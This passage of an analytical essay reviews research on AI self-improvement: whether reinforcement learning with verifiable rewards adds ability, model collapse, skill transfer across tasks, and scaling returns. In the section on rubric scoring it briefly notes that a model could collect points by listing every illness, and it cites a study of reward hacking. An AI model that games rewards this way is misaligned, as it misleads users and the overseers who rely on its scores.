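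The objection weakens the mathematics results but does not overturn them. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. On AIME, they found one for five of the six problems they could classify. They also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues checked their judge model by hand, but it was trained on a reasoning model's output and may favour reasoning in that style.

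### Training that avoids the loss

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 tends to fall but attribute this to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. Developers often generate eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the model's range of solutions.

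A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on about 7,500 problems, going through the full set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model with a constant 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the problem could look impossible in one test and solvable in the next.

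Their intervention is better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. A refined version that gives these problems most of the weight kept much of the usual gain in single-attempt accuracy. It also raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 16 to 19 out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. These results show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model, but the evidence that it broadens one is weaker.

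Longer and more varied training may also add new ability. ProRL (2025) extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps. Wen and colleagues describe a study by Liu and others, apparently ProRL, that found new reasoning patterns after training but also reported a drop in pass@k. The study suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin.

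*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model stopped improving after 3,000 training steps, and that more of the same training made it worse at mathematics. It started to improve again when it made 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. The paper's analysis suggests that with few attempts, a rare correct answer may not appear, and training can then make it rarer while strengthening the answers that did appear. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options out of 128,000, training with a very large number of attempts made every correct option more probable. The plateau was therefore not a fixed limit, but higher average accuracy does not by itself show that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

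### Practice with tools

Silver and Sutton want agents that act and observe over many steps, which a model that writes one answer cannot do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability to such agents or only makes their existing ability reliable. They used 200 problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. For some questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, the second search depends on what the first one finds, so a model allowed only one search cannot look up the answer however often it tries.

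The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The base model solved 77. The trained model solved 81, including five that the base model had missed, but missed one that the base model had solved. On mathematics without tools, which the training had not covered, both models solved 84, and each solved three that the other missed.

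Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability, but only six problems changed, and they split five to one. If training had no effect and each was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. A copy trained on worked examples for the same 200 problems solved only 73 questions. The practised model solved nine questions that this copy could not, and the copy solved one that the practised model could not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

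The practised model mostly used search strategies that the base model already had, but it got better at drawing conclusions from what it found. That fits the example of the 20-step proof, in which more reliable steps make a new result achievable. *KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning raised an agent's best score regardless of how many attempts it was given, and that the agent solved previously unsolved tasks.

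### Where the dispute stands

Two experiments from November 2026 had similar results, but researchers interpreted them differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They call this sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. But by the pass@k test, the gain at 256 attempts is a small expansion of the model's ability.

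They also planted mistakes in worked problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, so training had not noticeably improved the model's internal representation of errors. This supports their view, although a model could learn a new method without getting better at recognising mistakes.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes flatly that reinforcement learning makes existing ability more reliable and does not add new ability. But its evidence at 64 attempts is a drop from 20 to 19 problems solved out of 30.

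*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a split between researchers who think RLVR only brings out existing ability and others who report that it produces new combined skills. The second group often uses artificial puzzles to control what a model has already learned, and finds substantial gains in pass@k.

The experiments suggest that standard RLVR on single-answer problems mostly makes existing ability more reliable, and that prolonged training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Models do learn to solve some problems they couldn't solve before, but on ordinary benchmarks these are usually only a few percent of the total. The best open evidence of larger gains comes from self-play with guided problem setting. Bailey and colleagues' model, trained this way, proved theorems that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never did.

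These experiments mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders generally cannot get the base versions of the strongest models, including the one behind OpenAI's proofs of open problems, so they cannot run the comparison.

### When every attempt fails

Discovery is difficult because training cannot reinforce a success that never occurs. With a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, so every advantage is 0. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer would need about 125,000 groups of eight to expect one success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from.

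Every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero got feedback even when both sides played at random, whereas a language model that tries random text on a hard problem gets no reward. Yue and colleagues note that a model's earlier training solves this by leading it towards sensible answers, but also keeps it close to the answers it already tends to give. Most other answers are nonsense, so training discourages them in general. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* also cites a theoretical result by Foster and others (2025) that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

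Making more attempts helps up to a point. At a 1% success rate, going from eight attempts to 512 reduces the chance that all of them fail from 92% to 0.6%. But at a success rate of one in 100,000, the chance that all 512 fail is still 99.5%, and each problem takes 64 times as many attempts.

Practising on easier problems first works much better, when such problems exist. In the 20-step proof, where the model gets each step right half the time, a full attempt succeeds about once in a million. If the proof splits into four lemmas of five steps each, the model proves a given lemma 3% of the time, and eight attempts include at least one success 22% of the time. After practising the lemmas, the model has a realistic chance of completing the full proof. Setting useful problems matters so much because a person or program has to find lemmas that lead to the target.

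Hints have a similar effect. If a developer shows the model the first 15 steps of a 20-step solution, the model has to find only the last five, and the developer can show fewer steps as the model improves. But the developer needs a solution, or at least a correct beginning, to take hints from. Hints can therefore help a model catch up with people more easily than they can help it solve problems nobody has solved.

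Search can make progress before it finds a complete solution if there is feedback along the way. If a checker could show after each step whether it was the right one, the model would need about 40 single-step tries to complete the proof, rather than a million full attempts. But a proof checker confirms only that a step is valid, so AlphaProof had to learn to judge whether a step brought it closer to a proof.

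Partial credit provides this kind of feedback with less effort, such as by rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Sun and others (2025) in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved at the start, provided the reward was detailed enough. However, an approach that earns partial credit may never lead to a full solution.

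A model can also learn when all its answers are wrong, if its developers do not subtract the mean reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give every wrong answer a reward of −1, so eight wrong answers each become less probable, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. This helps when the model keeps repeating a few mistakes, but it does little when millions of different wrong answers remain.

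### Whether a closed loop can create information

A more general objection holds that a closed loop cannot create information, so a model that trains on its own output can never know more than it did at the start. In one sense this is a theorem. Let *W* be a fact about the world and *M* a model trained on data about it. Let *f*(*M*) be anything computed from the model without further contact with the world. The data processing inequality is

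$$I(W; f(M)) \le I(W; M)$$

Here *I* is the number of bits one thing reveals about another. This in effect formalizes Wei and colleagues' objection to self-play without outside data.

However, this definition of information, from the mathematician Claude Shannon, doesn't account for the work of calculation. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so someone who knows the number gains no Shannon information by learning the factors. The same is true of numbers with hundreds of digits, even though no known method can factor some of them in a practical amount of time. A loop can turn implicit knowledge into usable knowledge, and the theorem sets no limit on how valuable that is.

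John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, made a similar distinction when he studied machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his view that a machine below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more so. By complexity he meant the "potentiality to do things", not the length of a description. Nobody has a way to measure this in language models, so his threshold remains an analogy.

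AlphaGo Zero shows how little outside information a system can need to learn. Its first training run produced 4.9 million game results. At no more than one bit each, they total about 600 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long novel in plain text. The system calculated everything else from the rules of Go.

The objection also applies only to closed loops. Both Alhajir and colleagues and Silver and Sutton propose loops that receive new information from the environment. For them the practical limit is how much information each result carries. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a pass or fail provides on average

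$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

| Chance of success | Bits per result | Results needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of success, a failure provides very little information because it was almost certain given the model's record, while a success provides about 10 bits.

Worked examples provide much more information than a pass or fail result. If each token in a 1,000-token solution gives a model half a bit of new information on average, reading the solution provides 500 bits, while a pass or fail on the model's own attempt provides at most one. This helps explain why distillation can quickly teach a model what it may never find through practice. Measurements fall in between. A reading that is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values carries about 10 bits, so a model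 can learn far more per attempt when the environment returns detailed measurements or error messages than when it returns only pass or fail.

### Why training on model output causes collapse

In model collapse, a loop loses information it once had. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarise it, Shumailov and others (2024) found that models lose variety over successive generations as their training data becomes more artificial, until whole kinds of output disappear.

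The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose one in 100 of an old model's documents uses a rare proof technique, and developers train a new model on only 100 of those documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the technique. If so, the new model cannot learn it from them, and neither can any later model trained the same way. Rare material is more likely to disappear this way than common material. Each model also copies the previous model's mistakes and adds its own.

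Gerstgrasser and others (2024) showed that the outcome changes if developers keep the original data. Suppose each generation estimates an average from 1,000 examples. If the examples all come from the previous generation, every round adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times what it was after the first. Suppose instead that each generation learns from all the examples so far, including the originals. In round *t*, the new examples make up only 1/*t* of the pool, and the expected squared error, relative to the first round, is

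$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} < 1.65$$

The error stays bounded, but it is still higher than with the 1,000 original examples alone. Keeping the originals prevents the loss, although the model still doesn't improve by training on its own output. Dohmatob and others (2024), whom Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite, reached a more pessimistic result. They showed that even a tiny share of artificial data can stop further gains from a larger training set. The two findings are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

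### Filtering by a verifier

Each verdict from a verifier adds information from outside the model, which unfiltered output lacks. In Pu and colleagues' self-play experiment, the model learned Python when the practice problems were checked by execution and collapsed without that check.

Removing every wrong answer does not preserve the variety of right ones. Yue and colleagues trained models with an automatic check on every answer, and the models still lost the ability to solve some problems they could solve before. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues attribute both model collapse and the loss of diversity to weak verification. The RLVR results suggest that this explanation of lost diversity is incomplete, because diversity can shrink under a strong verifier too.

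Zhang, Yuan and Zhang interpret collapse as a loss of entropy, which measures how varied a model's output is. But entropy also falls when a model stops giving wrong answers, so a fall is not a reliable warning. Pass@k at large *k* is a better guide to whether the model is losing correct approaches, which is what developers need to know.

Alhajir and colleagues hypothesise that collapse will be less of a problem if developers choose training data by whether it passed a test against reality, instead of by how closely it resembles human text. This is plausible for errors. A script that gained no disk space never enters the archive, so failed scripts cannot accumulate there. But each training example also contains the agent's reasoning, which the test does not check. A script can work for reasons that the agent has misunderstood, and the false explanation then enters the training data with it.

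The hypothesis has much less support when it comes to variety, because the archive holds only successes and most of them will come from common methods. The strategy agent's memory and the barriers that people add encourage variety. If they work, the model would stay varied because of them rather than because of the reality test.

The archive also covers only one narrow activity, so a model retrained on it could lose unrelated skills even if every script in the archive worked. Alhajir and colleagues suggest storing new learning in small add-on sets of weights, or freezing the most active parts of the network and retraining the rest. Mixing in the original training data would protect those skills more directly, but developers who start from a downloadable model such as Qwen usually do not have that data.

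A proper test would retrain one copy of the model on all its scripts, another on only the successful ones, and a third on the successful ones mixed with ordinary text. After several rounds, researchers would compare how many old and new problems each copy could solve in one attempt and in several hundred.

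## Whether skill in measurable tasks spreads to other tasks

When practice improves an AI's ability, it does so at tasks that developers can score. Premise 6 is that this ability spreads to other tasks. If it does not, a self-improvement loop could produce superhuman ability in mathematics and programming without coming close to superintelligence.

One reason to expect skill to spread is the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that even a simple goal demands many skills in a rich enough environment. Another is that mathematics and programming may teach general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and giving up on an approach that isn't working. *X-Reasoner* (2025) calls mathematics an "anchor domain" for this kind of learning. It reports that a model trained only on written mathematics questions also improved in other subjects and on questions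 with images.

Skill in measurable tasks may not spread to other tasks, because training strengthens whatever earns reward, and the results of much valuable work are slow or expensive to obtain, or are disputed. A teacher's influence on a pupil may take ten years to show, and economists still argue about the effects of old policies. An AI system can't be trained directly on such work through a feedback loop, so any improvement at it has to come from training on other tasks.

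### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with the same starting model and problems from the same data set, and added Google's Gemma 3. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

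| Test | Qwen (2025) | Qwen (2026) | Gemma (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
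| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| ToolUse (issuing exact commands) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

In both experiments, mathematics practice made Qwen better at programming, science and planning. Results for following instructions and spotting made-up facts held steady or improved in the first experiment but got worse in the second. Gemma often changed in the opposite direction from Qwen, getting better at using tools and worse at science and planning. A gain in mathematics therefore doesn't reliably predict how other skills will change.

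The planning test also shows how easily a gain can look larger than it is. The two trained Qwen models scored almost the same, but the untrained model scored 10.7 in one experiment and 54.3 in the other. An untrained model may know an answer and still fail to give it in the form the test expects, so the lower figure probably reflects how the researchers ran the test. This matters because Huan and colleagues summarise transfer as an index:

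$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

The reported index for reasoning tests outside mathematics is about 80%. It would be about 14% if the planning score had started at 54.3 and everything else had stayed the same.

A similar doubt applies to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). It reports that practice at finding counterexamples to mathematical claims raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MATH500 score from 13% to 65%, and attributes the gain to transfer. But *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6% on the same test for a Qwen3 base model of that size before any further training.

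Losses can be superficial too. In one tool-use problem, the model had to request facts about axolotls with a single command. Before the mathematics training, Qwen did this correctly. Afterward, it issued the same command but then simulated more of the exchange and repeated its request, which made the answer wrong. It could still choose the right command, but it had apparently learned to keep writing.

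### Why one skill improves and another suffers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both outcomes with a simple model in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Practice changes how often it picks each strategy, and similar problems inherit the change. With one practice problem *x* and a new problem *x*′, the probability of picking strategy *z* on the new problem becomes

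$$\pi(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, and *c* measures how much the system's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap.

Suppose training raises the system's chance of picking strategy A on the practice problem from 50% to 90%, and lowers its chance of picking B from 50% to 10%. On a new problem with *c* = 0.5, its chance of picking A rises from 30% to 56%. This nearly doubles the success rate if only A solves the new problem, but lowers it from 70% to 44% if only B does.

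The researchers found changes of this kind in Qwen's answers. On one programming problem, Qwen used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search, in eight of 16 attempts before training on mathematics and in all 16 afterward.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also finds that transfer depends on which strategy a model learns. In puzzles about unknown functions on strings of characters, practice on one-to-one functions improved a model's results on functions that are not one-to-one, even though those tests required several solutions and so resembled the practice less. On this account, training on a demanding goal helps with other tasks to the extent that they call for the same strategies.

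### Subjects that need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models on one of six subjects at a time, using 3,000 problems from each. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after practising other subjects. They generally improved little at logic puzzles, predicting the behaviour of programs and answering questions about tables unless they had practised the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest this is because the models had already seen far more mathematics, code and science in earlier training. If so, some of the apparent spread of skill comes from models getting better at using what they already knew.

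Models that have practised a subject can score far higher on it than models that have practised only other subjects. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had practised on mathematics scored 1% or less on these puzzles, while a model of the same size that had practised on all six subjects, including such puzzles, scored 39%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at roughly 30%.

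Training a model on harder problems can improve its score on similar problems but lower its score on other tasks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 15.8% when trained on a mix. But its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, was 73.1%, compared with 82.3%. A self-improvement loop has to keep moving on to harder problems, so it may lose skill at other tasks in the same way.

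Some transfer is hard to predict. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practising games improved a 3-billion-parameter model's algebra by 21.8%, even though the model did poorly at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics practice helped with puzzles but often hurt programming, the opposite of what happened to Qwen3-14B.

Transfer between similar tasks is more dependable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model improved by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside programming benchmarks after practising on 1,700 programming tasks. The self-play model that repaired its own bugs also got better at repairing bugs described in ordinary language. Both results involve only programming, so they provide little evidence about whether skill spreads to other fields, such as diplomacy.

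Developers can also broaden a model's skills by training it on more subjects. A model that practised on all six subjects together did about as well in each as a model that had practised on that subject alone, and sometimes better. A training loop might therefore produce broad skills even if little skill spreads from one subject to another. But developers would need problems and a verifier for every subject, and nobody has either for many valuable kinds of work.

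### Scoring open-ended work

One way to bring such work into a loop is to replace the exact verifier with a model. A reward model gives an answer a single score, while a judge model can check the answer against each criterion in a written rubric, one at a time. For medical advice, a rubric might give five points for naming the most dangerous possibility, three for explaining when to see a doctor and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would earn seven out of ten.

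Yin and colleagues measured what a reward model can add by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems with an exact check of the final answer. Another trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its replies without seeing any correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, exact check | Chat, reward model |
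|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Practice at conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice at mathematics did, but mathematics practice left the model well behind in conversation. This is evidence that skill spreads, but mostly from conversation to tasks with exact checks, while the argument depends on spread in the other direction. Some of the conversational gain from mathematics may also come from an untrained model learning to give complete answers.

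Both the prompts and the reward mattered. Using the reward model instead of the exact check on mathematics problems raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points. A reward model can favour better replies only if the prompt allows some replies to be better than others.

These gains bring a model closer to what people already like, which is different from exceeding human ability. The reward model learned from human preferences, and another AI model judged the conversation tests. Replies also got longer, but the chat-trained model still led 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

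*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes rubrics for reinforcement learning in subjects without exact verifiers. Rubrics make a score easier to inspect, but the people who write them have to know what a good answer contains. If a model noticed something important that no doctor had thought of, it would get no credit for that under a rubric for medical advice. A model could also collect points by listing every illness it knew. Researchers have begun to study this kind of gaming, for example in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

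### Whether diffusion models would generalise better

Alhajir and colleagues expect diffusion models to solve the problem of getting skills to spread to other tasks. They say that transformers need far more training than usual before they generalise well, and that even then they are bad at combining skills because they predict one token after another. In their view, diffusion models are better at combining skills and at programming, and do not need the extra training.

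The comparison is slightly off because a transformer is a type of network, while diffusion is a way of producing output. Developers can build a diffusion language model out of a transformer. The choice is between writing an answer one token at a time and refining a scrambled or blank answer over several steps. Refinement could plausibly help with code because it would let a model change the start of a program after working out the end.

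As evidence, Alhajir and colleagues cite Okawa and others (2023), who trained diffusion models on an artificial task and found that the ability to combine skills depends on the product of the abilities in each one. As with the 20-step proof, the combined ability can seem to appear suddenly even when each skill improves steadily.

But the same multiplication applies to any model whose success depends on several skills, so it gives no reason to prefer diffusion. The experiment was also very different from retraining a language model on its own successes. Qwen and Gemma both write one token at a time, and Qwen carried some skill from mathematics to programming after only 200 training steps. Alhajir and colleagues list a comparison of the two kinds of model as future work. Without that comparison, diffusion is reasonable to try but does little to support premise 6.

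### The warm start problem and forgetting

A trained model's resistance to new data, which is one half of the warm start problem, does not seem to seriously hinder a single round of training. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of their model's gains in mathematics and programming.

Alhajir and colleagues suggest storing new learning in small add-ons made with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to a larger table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 add-on for it contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Alhajir and colleagues hope that an add-on could hold a general rule linking many particular discoveries, and that developers could move it from one model to another. That remains speculative,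 but small add-ons can carry useful skills. The model that practised on 1,700 programming tasks, for example, learned through a rank-32 add-on.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate a larger model's worked solutions in mathematics, its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the score only to 59.6%. The researchers think the results differ because reinforcement learning strengthens all the strategies that work, roughly in proportion to how often the model already used them, while imitation strengthens only those in the examples.

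This supports loops in which a model learns from its own fresh attempts. The archive that Alhajir and colleagues propose is a less clear case, because an old script may come from a version of the model that worked quite differently. Small losses could also add up over many rounds. A model that lost 2% of its remaining skill at an unpractised task in every round would have about 36% of its original skill left after 50 rounds.

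In continual learning, a system keeps learning after its initial training. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a large open problem that many researchers are working on. One partial solution is to leave the model's weights unchanged and store discoveries as documents it can look up. This avoids forgetting, but the model has to find the right document and understand it, and its underlying skill stays the same.

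Sutton is much more confident. According to Sequoia Capital, he considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm keeps resetting a small number of little-used units in a network so they can learn something new. This directly addresses a network's difficulty learning new things, but protecting old skills is a separate requirement. The algorithm would have to do both in a very large language model to justify his confidence.

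### The abstraction barrier

A system could be good at every existing subject and still be unable to create a new one. This concern underlies the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They suggest that AI's rapid progress on benchmarks may reflect mastery of ideas that people have already defined, and that any superhuman performance may come from speed and memory.

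Lerchner argues that computation manipulates symbols, but something must first connect those symbols to the world. A thermometer reading is useful to a program because somebody already had the concept of temperature. He concludes that computation cannot discover basic new concepts without an agent that experiences the world. In summarising his argument, *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) says that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions that people claim they generate.

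AlphaZero is the best evidence against the strong version of this claim. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and others (2023) found chess concepts new to people that AlphaZero had learned through computation and practice, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Lerchner could reply that people had supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, so the program never had to decide what the basic objects were. That is true, but it would limit AI much less, since much of science and mathematics also consists of finding new concepts within a framework that somebody else supplied.

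The example is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero did not start from human concepts, but it suggests that practice in an environment could help a language model get beyond them. Genewein and colleagues themselves list interactive learning and reinforcement learning as possible ways through the barrier. Ding and Wang (2026) make the related argument in *Grounded Scaling* that a model needs evidence from outside language to tell whether a new concept corresponds to anything real, and that interaction can supply it. Both work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and they consider commercial supply chains an especially good source of such evidence. They also list experiments that could prove them wrong.

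If a barrier holds back individual systems, a large group of them might still achieve more than any human organisation by working quickly and dividing up tasks. But they would be using human concepts, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this would count as "true ASI".

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world is too complex for any agent or simulator to capture. This is another reason skills may not spread easily to other tasks. A skill learned in a simulator fits only the simplified world it represents, so the agent has to keep learning after it leaves the simulator.

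Suppose a price moves up or down by a random amount each day, typically about one dollar. An agent that learned the price only once will typically be off by about $10 after 100 days and $20 after 400. An agent that checks the price every day will be off by only about a dollar. More or better training data from before day one would not help the first agent. Much of the real world changes like this, partly because people and other AI systems are learning too.

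Real environments are also less reliable than training environments. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If faults such as outdated listings leave each step with a 90% chance of success, and the faults are independent, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time. An agent trained in a simulator without such faults would have had no practice recovering from them.

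The hypothesis is almost certainly right that every simulator leaves something out, since a complete one would have to include the agent and everything it affects. How much that matters depends on the task. AlphaEvolve used a simulator to find its rule for Google's data centres, and the rule worked in the real ones. Genewein and colleagues also point to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a generalist that learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks with simple dynamics. Training on varied simulated tasks can therefore teach some general skill, even though Sutton and Javed call synthetic data a mistake.

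Their view is a better fit for markets, politics and medicine, where conditions change and a wrong approximation can do harm. In these fields, the ability to keep learning is the skill that most needs to spread. Language models whose weights stay fixed between training runs can keep learning only as far as they can use notes and recent text.

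## Whether each round of improvement pays for the next

A system can improve in every round of training and still never get past a fixed level. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a model's score, and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. With a first gain *g* and a ratio *q*, the total after *n* rounds is

$$g\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

That comes to 33.6 points after five rounds and 44.6 after ten, and it approaches 50 without reaching it. At a ratio of 0.95, the limit would be 200. If the ratio stays at 1 or above, there is no limit.

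Premise 7, that returns do not fade before superintelligence, can hold even if the loop has a limit, as long as the total gain exceeds the distance to superintelligence, which nobody knows. The loop with a limit of 50 points overtakes the best people in its eighth round if they score 40 points above the starting model, but it never catches up if they score 60 points above it, even though the model improves every round.

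To estimate the ratio, developers would have to measure the gains from several rounds that used the same amount of computing and human help. If they doubled the computing every round, steady gains could hide falling returns. Small measurement errors can also greatly change the estimated limit on improvement. If the first two gains are 10 and 8 points, each uncertain by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 7/11, which implies a limit of about 30 points, to 9/9, which implies no limit.

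The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure improvement. A model whose accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% gains half as many percentage points each round as in the one before, but it also halves its errors each round, which looks like a constant rate of improvement. Any score with a maximum must eventually flatten. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) avoids this limit by measuring how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks falls, since a cost can keep halving.

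### How reinforcement learning scales with computing

The largest open study of returns within a single training run is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor), mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured the share of attempts at them that succeeded. This pass rate *R* closely followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computing *C*:

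$$R = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With the chosen values *R*₀ = 20%, *A* = 60%, *B* = 2 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 2,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives the following results.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained from the last doubling |
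|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0% | – |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 12.0 |
| 8,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 |
| 16,000 | 59.4% | 1.7 |
| 32,000 | 59.8% | 0.5 |

The curves predicted real training well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and results from the next 50,000 followed it closely. So when a fixed model practises on a fixed set of problems, its gains shrink as training continues, and developers can often estimate in advance where performance will level off.

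But the ceiling rose when the researchers changed the set-up. In one comparison, using more precise numbers to calculate the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model beat the small model's best result with a sixth of the training computation. A plateau therefore shows that one combination of model, method and problems has reached its limit, and a loop that could keep changing all three might keep improving.

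Later work gives a reason to be careful about the ceilings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing could both fit the progress of training, because the plateau appears only late. Predictions remained accurate up to about twice the computing in mathematics, but were less reliable in programming and planning.

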